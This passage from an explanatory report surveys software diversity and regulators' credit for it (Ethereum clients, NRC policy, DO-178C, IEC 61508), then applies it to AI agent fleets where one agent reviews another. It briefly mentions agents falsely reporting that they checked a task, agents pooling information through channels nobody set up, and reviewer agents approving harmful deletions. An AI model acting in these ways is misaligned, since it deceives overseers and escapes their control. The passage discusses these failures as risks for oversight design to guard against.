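The mistake was in the primary software, but it stopped the launch because two different systems had to work together. The four primary computers agreed with one another and might have flown without trouble. A second version therefore adds a connection between versions that can fail even when each version could do its job alone. An agent fleet could have the same problem if a reviewing agent from another developer expected records in a different format and rejected sound work.

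### Ethereum's separately written clients

Ethereum, a blockchain network, uses software diversity on a much larger scale. Its validators deposit the network's currency as a stake and vote on which transactions to add to a shared record. They can choose among several programs, called clients, that separate teams have written to the same specification.

The network treats part of the record as final once validators with at least two-thirds of the total stake have voted for it. The danger from a faulty client therefore depends on how much of the stake relies on it:

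- If the share is above one-third and those validators stop voting or follow an invalid record, the others can't reach two-thirds. New transactions may continue, but the network can't make them final until the validators recover or the protocol has sufficiently reduced the stake of those that are absent.
- If the share is above two-thirds, the faulty client's validators can make an invalid record final by themselves. Correct clients will reject it, which splits the network. Validators that voted for the invalid record may be unable to rejoin the others without casting contradictory votes, for which the protocol confiscates part of their stake.

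Every validator also needs two kinds of client, one to process transactions and one to handle voting. Variety in one kind doesn't protect against a fault in the other. In January 2024, an estimated 84 percent of validators used one client, Geth, to process transactions, well above the two-thirds threshold.

The main network has survived several client failures. The shares are approximate:

| Date | Client at fault | Share of the network affected | Result |
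|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Prysm and Teku | More than one-third of stake | Finality stopped twice, for about 25 minutes and then about an hour |
| January 2024 | Nethermind | 8% of validators | Finality continued |
| September 2025 | Reth | 5% of transaction-processing clients | Finality continued |
| December 2025 | Prysm | About a quarter of votes missing at the worst point | Finality continued, but validators missed 248 blocks |

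In May 2023, two separately written Ethereum clients had the same weakness and became overloaded while processing valid but outdated votes. Lighthouse, another client, handled those votes differently and kept working. Users could still make transactions, which the Ethereum Foundation credited to client diversity. In December 2025, participation fell to about 75 percent, and losing another 9 percent of votes would have stopped finality.

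Separately written programs can share a mistake in their settings rather than their code, as happened in February 2025 on Holesky, one of Ethereum's test networks. Geth, Nethermind and Besu, three clients built by separate teams, all had the wrong address for a contract in their settings for the network. Clients with the right address were in the minority, so after an upgrade most validators accepted an invalid block. The network took about two weeks to regain finality. Because the currency on a test network has no value, the failure mainly lost people time.

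### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

These histories show that identical units can fail together in service and that a different unit can keep working when they do, but not how much diversity reduces the risk. Nobody has flown one fleet of A320s with two types of computer and an otherwise identical fleet with one. Comparing the accident records of Airbus and Boeing aircraft wouldn't isolate the effect of software, because the aircraft differ in too many other ways.

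Serious failures are also too rare for service records to reveal a difference between designs. Traverse and colleagues reported more than 40 million flight hours on Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, and regulators limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Even 40 million hours without such a failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 13 million per hour. Confirming the required rate would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, and measuring a difference between two designs with rates that low would take even longer.

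The published cases are also a selective sample. A destroyed rocket leads to a public inquiry, while a successful switch to a backup computer may leave only a maintenance record. Ethereum comes closest to a fair comparison, because many clients process the same transactions at the same time and outsiders can see when votes are missing. But the clients' shares keep changing, and there have been too few failures to estimate how often two clients will fail together.

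Applying this experience to agents also requires checking that separate groups really are separate. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) summarises reports from 2026 of agents with separate assignments pooling information through channels that nobody had set up for that purpose, so groups designed to be separate may still share information in practice.

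## How much credit safety regulators give for software diversity

A regulator has to approve a protection system before the system has any service record. If the designers used diverse software, the regulator must decide how much credit to give it, meaning how far to lower the estimated risk or relax other safety work. Nuclear and aviation regulators accept diversity as a safeguard, but they don't let designers assume that separately written versions fail independently.

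### What multiplying failure rates would save

Salako and Strigini explain why designers would like to multiply the failure probabilities of separate versions. Suppose one correct version out of three is enough to keep a plant safe, and each version fails on no more than 1 demand in 100. If the versions failed independently, all three would fail together on no more than 1 demand in a million. Demonstrating 1 in 100 with 99 percent confidence takes about 460 tests without a failure, and demonstrating 1 in a million takes about 4.6 million. Multiplying the probabilities would avoid nearly all of that testing, but the Eckhardt-Lee model and the launch-program experiment both showed that designers cannot simply assume independence.

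An applicant could test for joint failures directly, but that takes as many tests as demonstrating the same reliability for a single program. A very reliable system would need too many tests for anyone to measure the remaining correlation before the system enters service.

Regulators also have no standard correction to apply for dependence between failures. Bishop describes an experiment in which separate teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor-protection programs. Researchers switched individual faults on and off in early versions and compared each pair's rate of joint failure with the rate expected if the faults were independent. Some pairs caused joint failures far more often than expected, mostly because of problems in the requirements specification, while others did so far less often. In some of the pairs with low rates, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and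 the other's only a wrong 0, so the two programs were never wrong together.

### US nuclear policy since 1993

American regulators asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-mode failures as early as 1969. Digital protection systems made the problem more pressing, because redundant channels often run identical software. In July 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy requiring applicants to assess the plant's defences and analyse each possible common-cause failure against every event in the plant's accident analysis. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of protection, meaning one unlikely to suffer the same failure. Applicants also had to give operators independent displays and controls.

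The commissioners considered these failures less likely than the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand, so they let analysts use realistic assumptions about the plant instead of worst-case ones.

The 1993 policy did not let applicants argue that good design made a diverse backup unnecessary for the most important digital systems. In August 2022 Dorman, then the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to change this. Dorman (2022) argued in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that digital design and risk analysis had matured. The commissioners approved the proposal with edits on 25 May 2023. An applicant may now show that other measures prevent or mitigate a failure, or that the failure adds too little risk to matter. An applicant who can show neither must still provide a diverse backup.

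The NRC staff had also proposed to keep the requirement for independent control-room displays and controls, so applicants would have needed an exemption to depart from it. The approved policy instead lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant is equally safe.

NRC staff apply the policy to individual applications using the agency's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity*, better known as Branch Technical Position 7-19. The current version is Revision 9, from May 2024. Applicants do not have to follow it, but they must justify any alternative they use.

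### How an applicant earns the credit

The review covers four matters:

1. The applicant classifies the system by its importance to safety. A reactor-trip system, which shuts the reactor down, needs a detailed assessment. A minor system may not, provided it has no connection to a more important one and its failure would do no serious harm.
2. The applicant looks for ways in which a hidden design defect could disable redundant parts together or make them act when they should not.
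3. For each of these failures, the applicant either removes it from further consideration, provides a diverse means, shows that the consequences would be acceptable, or shows that the added risk is small.
4. The applicant shows that operators can still monitor the plant and start its critical safety functions by hand.

Diversity within a digital system can remove a failure from further consideration only under strict conditions. Each diverse portion must be able to perform the safety function alone. The portions can't rely on common components or share a power supply, memory or communication link whose failure could defeat the function. They also can't share engineering or maintenance tools that could affect all of them. Each portion must be reliable in the conditions where the plant needs it, and the operator must test it periodically.

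Two agents from different developers that read one lesson store would have trouble meeting these conditions, because the store is a shared resource.

When a system meets the conditions, reviewers studying a common-cause failure in one part of it may assume that the diverse parts work as designed. The NRC therefore gives full credit or none, and the applicant doesn't need to calculate how much diversity reduces the chance of a joint failure.

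Testing can also remove a failure from consideration, but only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change of operating mode. Such testing is feasible for a simple device but not for a language model, which can receive more different prompts than anyone could test.

If a significant failure remains, the applicant usually needs a separate means of protection. This can be an existing system, a new one or an action by the operators. It can use equipment that does not meet the standards for safety systems, as long as that equipment is good enough for the job, and it can perform a different function from the one that failed. For manual action, the applicant must show that operators have enough time and can perform the action reliably. The manual controls should connect downstream of the equipment that might fail, so that the operators'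 command doesn't pass through it.

Reviewers must also consider unwanted actions. An emergency cooling system that starts only partly but reports full success may take operators longer to sort out than one that doesn't start at all. A fleet operator faces a similar difficulty when an agent wrongly reports that it has checked a task.

### Kinds of diversity

Two technical reports for the NRC classify the ways in which systems can differ. NUREG/CR-6303, from 1994, has six categories. The fleet examples in this table are loose analogies and do not come from the report:

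| Category | Example in a reactor | Possible counterpart in a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An analogue circuit backs up a digital computer | A fixed rule checks a model's decision |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers supply the computers | Different developers supply the models |
| Functional | One system inserts control rods and another injects boron | One system blocks bad deletions and another restores deleted data |
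| Human | Separate teams design the systems | Separate teams write the prompts and approve lessons |
| Signal | One channel measures pressure and another temperature | Agents consult separate monitoring sources |
| Software | The programs use different algorithms | The agents use different workflows |

NUREG/CR-7007, from 2010, divides equipment diversity into differences in manufacturer and in the hardware that processes the logic. It replaces the human category with one for the whole development life cycle, and the software category with one for logic. It also distinguishes systems that use different technologies, such as analogue and digital, from those that use different versions of one technology.

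The 2010 report includes a method for scoring how diverse a system is. The NRC warns reviewers that nobody has benchmarked this method and that a score should not be the only justification for a design. The programming experiments support this caution, because changing the programming language would raise a score but did little to stop agents from making the same geometric mistake in the launch programs.

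### Assuming that the failure happens

Nobody knows the probability of a common-cause failure, so the NRC's main method for showing that one adds little risk is to assume that it happens. The applicant calculates the plant's risk twice, once with the failure impossible and once with it certain. If the failure raises the yearly risk of reactor core damage by less than 1 in a million, and the yearly risk of a large early release of radioactive material by less than 1 in 10 million, normal design and verification are enough.

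This is a demanding test. Suppose a plant needs a certain safety function once every ten years. The test assumes that function fails every time, so everything else that could prevent core damage must fail in fewer than one in 100,000 of those events.

An applicant may use a probability below 1 if it is conservative and technically justified. But Dorman told the commissioners that, at least for the most important systems, the staff could not approve calculations that lower the probability because of good design techniques. Existing risk models often leave out the details of digital equipment, so they can't compare how much different techniques reduce risk.

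### Aviation

The main software standard in aviation is DO-178C, which the standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. Its term for diverse programs is multiple-version dissimilar software. According to the standard, developers usually cannot measure how dissimilar two versions are or how much protection the difference gives. They therefore normally add dissimilarity after the software has met the verification objectives for its level of criticality. A developer who wants to reduce verification because there are several versions has to justify the change and show equivalent coverage.

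DO-178C also recognises that dissimilarity can make the aircraft more likely to lose the function altogether, because the monitoring may disconnect working equipment when two versions disagree.

Rules for whole aircraft systems allow more credit. Under the 2010 edition of ARP4754, a standard from the engineering society SAE, a developer must normally build a system to level A, the most rigorous, if its failure could be catastrophic. If two independent systems would both have to fail to cause the catastrophe, the developer can build both to level B, or build one to level A and the other to a lower level, but no lower than C. Level B requires less verification work than level A. The credit is a fixed reduction in level. To get it, the developer must argue that the systems are independent, but no one has to estimate how often they will fail together.

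### British limits on reliability claims

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits how low a rate of common-cause failure applicants can claim. Under its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), last revised in January 2020, the claim for a simple system should generally be no better than 1 failure in 100,000 demands. For complex or novel systems, ONR may expect a weaker claim, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

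If two channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, multiplying the probabilities gives a joint failure rate of 1 in a million, but the general limit allows a claim of only 1 in 100,000. If complexity tightens the limit to 1 in 10,000, the second channel improves the claim only tenfold, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows no improvement over a single channel.

ONR considers computer-based safety systems too complex for traditional methods of reliability assessment. It asks for a reliability argument supported in several ways, including by evidence that the developers followed excellent practice and by independent checks of the finished system. Risk analysts still need a reliability figure for their models, and ONR has published research recommending more guidance on how those models should treat systematic software failures.

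According to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), nuclear regulators in different countries agree that plants need defence in depth and diversity against common-cause failure, but they accept different ways of showing that a plant has enough.

### The beta factor in IEC 61508

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general industry. Its 2010 edition includes the beta-factor method, which assumes that a fixed share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel at once. For two channels that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

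βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The βp term covers shared causes, and the other term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If β is 5 percent and p is 0.001, the βp term is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. This is fifty times the joint failure probability if the failures were independent, which is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. Adding the coincident failures raises the total only to about 0.000051.

The second channel in this example makes the system about twenty times as reliable as one channel. More reliable channels would hardly change that factor, because the common part falls only in proportion to p. In this method, a second channel can't improve reliability by a factor of more than 1/β.

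IEC 61508 describes the method as a way to estimate common-cause failures of hardware, where years of records on similar components can suggest a value for β. The method is not meant for software faults. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, a contractor report from June 2026, explains that software does not wear out and so has no meaningful failure rate in the way hardware does. If two channels run the same program on the same inputs, β is effectively 100 percent for software faults.

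Diverse programs should have a lower β, but 5 percent could still be far too low an estimate. In the earlier Eckhardt-Lee example, two separately developed versions failed together half as often as a single version did, so β was about 50 percent.

Even for digital hardware, the values of β are often assumptions. The NRC report includes calculations for a digital system that starts emergency cooling. The probability that the system was unavailable was 0.0000017 with a β of 0.01, 0.000019 with 0.1, and 0.000042 with 0.2. The result therefore varied about 25-fold with the assumed β, and the analysts had no suitable nuclear data for choosing it. The Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers also warns in its own guidance that the basic method applies to two redundant items, and that the adjusted values for larger voting arrangements are conjecture without any empirical basis.

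IEC 61508 deals with software faults mainly through requirements on how developers work, but it also gives a fixed amount of credit for redundancy. If a safety function would fail only when two sufficiently independent elements both had systematic faults, the pair can count as one level higher than either element alone. The standard has four levels, and the target failure probabilities for neighbouring levels differ by a factor of ten.

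For the highest level, the standard also favours programs written to different specifications over those written to the same one. This is sensible because separate teams have often copied an error from a shared specification. It also suggests that two agents with separate instructions and lessons deserve more credit than two models that share both.

### Whether the rules block better systems

The nuclear industry complains that strict rules on common-cause failure can keep old equipment in service. Thomas and Scarola (2018), in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, called the approval of digital systems a major impediment to replacing ageing analogue controls, and named common-cause failure as a particular difficulty. If digital equipment is more reliable, delaying it also reduces safety. The regulator doesn't dispute the benefit. Dorman told the commissioners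 that digital technologies increase reliability but also introduce new ways for redundant parts to fail together.

In 2023 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, objected to assuming that a common-cause failure is certain. Risk models already contain pessimistic assumptions, for example about fires, and the institute argued that adding another could distort the result. It wanted to use justified best estimates instead. NRC staff replied in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* that the available data and experience did not support such estimates. They pointed out that reviewers may accept a conservative probability below 1, and left open the use of best estimates if future experience supports them.

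Failure data are still limited. The June 2026 NRC report examined 636 potential digital failures that US plants reported between 1997 and 2023. The cause was unknown in 88.5 percent of the hardware failures and 61 percent of the software failures. An earlier study that it reviews found 97 digital failures in US plants between 2005 and 2016, of which 18 were actual or potential common-cause failures. That share is little help in estimating the chance that a system will fail when needed, because nobody knows how many demands the systems handled successfully.

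The staff did accept some of the institute's points. In the draft, they had asked for independent confirmation that an applicant's hazard analysis was correct and complete. The institute objected that this went beyond reasonable assurance, so in the final version the staff ask the applicant to show that the analysis is sufficiently correct and complete. The NRC also accepted the institute's example of a simple alternative to diversity, a watchdog timer that doesn't depend on the main software and puts equipment into a safe state if the software stops responding.

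The staff's answer is convincing on whether anyone can estimate the probability. It doesn't settle whether the rules make plants safer overall, which would require comparing the failures the rules prevent with the failures of old equipment that stays in service longer. The 2023 policy reduces the conflict by letting applicants avoid a second automatic system where they can justify another solution. The NRC is still developing the guidance and released drafts of two further volumes in March 2026 (*Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2026).

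### What a claim for an agent fleet would have to document

None of these rules specifies how much credit to give for using diverse AI models. DO-178C and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 predate today's language models. IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at all but the lowest of its four safety integrity levels, but fault correction is a narrower use of AI than having one agent review another's work.

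The existing rules still suggest what an operator would need to show. Suppose one agent proposes deleting customer databases and an agent from another developer must approve each deletion. An operator who wants credit for the second agent would have to document:

1. **The failure that the second agent should prevent.** Here it is the deletion of a database that somebody still needs. The operator should also consider the opposite error, in which the reviewer blocks a deletion that the law requires.
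2. **Everything the agents share.** The list would include lessons, monitoring data, retrieved documents, tools and the software that updates them, as well as anything known about common training data.
3. **How reliable each agent is alone.** A weak reviewer earns little credit, however different its mistakes are.
4. **How often both agents fail on the same case.** The test cases should resemble real requests, and some should include a false lesson or a wrong monitoring report.
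5. **A fallback that works if both agents are wrong.** The deletion tool could keep a recoverable copy for 30 days, under the control of software that neither agent can change.
6. **When the evidence expires.** A new model, tool or lesson can change which cases make both agents fail.

The fourth item would be the hardest to supply. If each agent wrongly approves 1 harmful deletion in 1,000, a β of 5 percent means that both agents wrongly approve the same deletion in 1 case in 20,000. Demonstrating that rate directly, with 99 percent confidence, takes about 92,000 test cases without a joint failure. If the lesson store changes every day, the result could be obsolete before the tests are finished.

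An operator could freeze the lessons between tests, but the agents would then learn more slowly. Otherwise, it could follow the NRC's approach and assume that both agents will approve a harmful deletion. To show that the system is safe, it would then have to show that staff can restore the data in time, even when the same false lesson has led agents to delete a thousand databases in one day.
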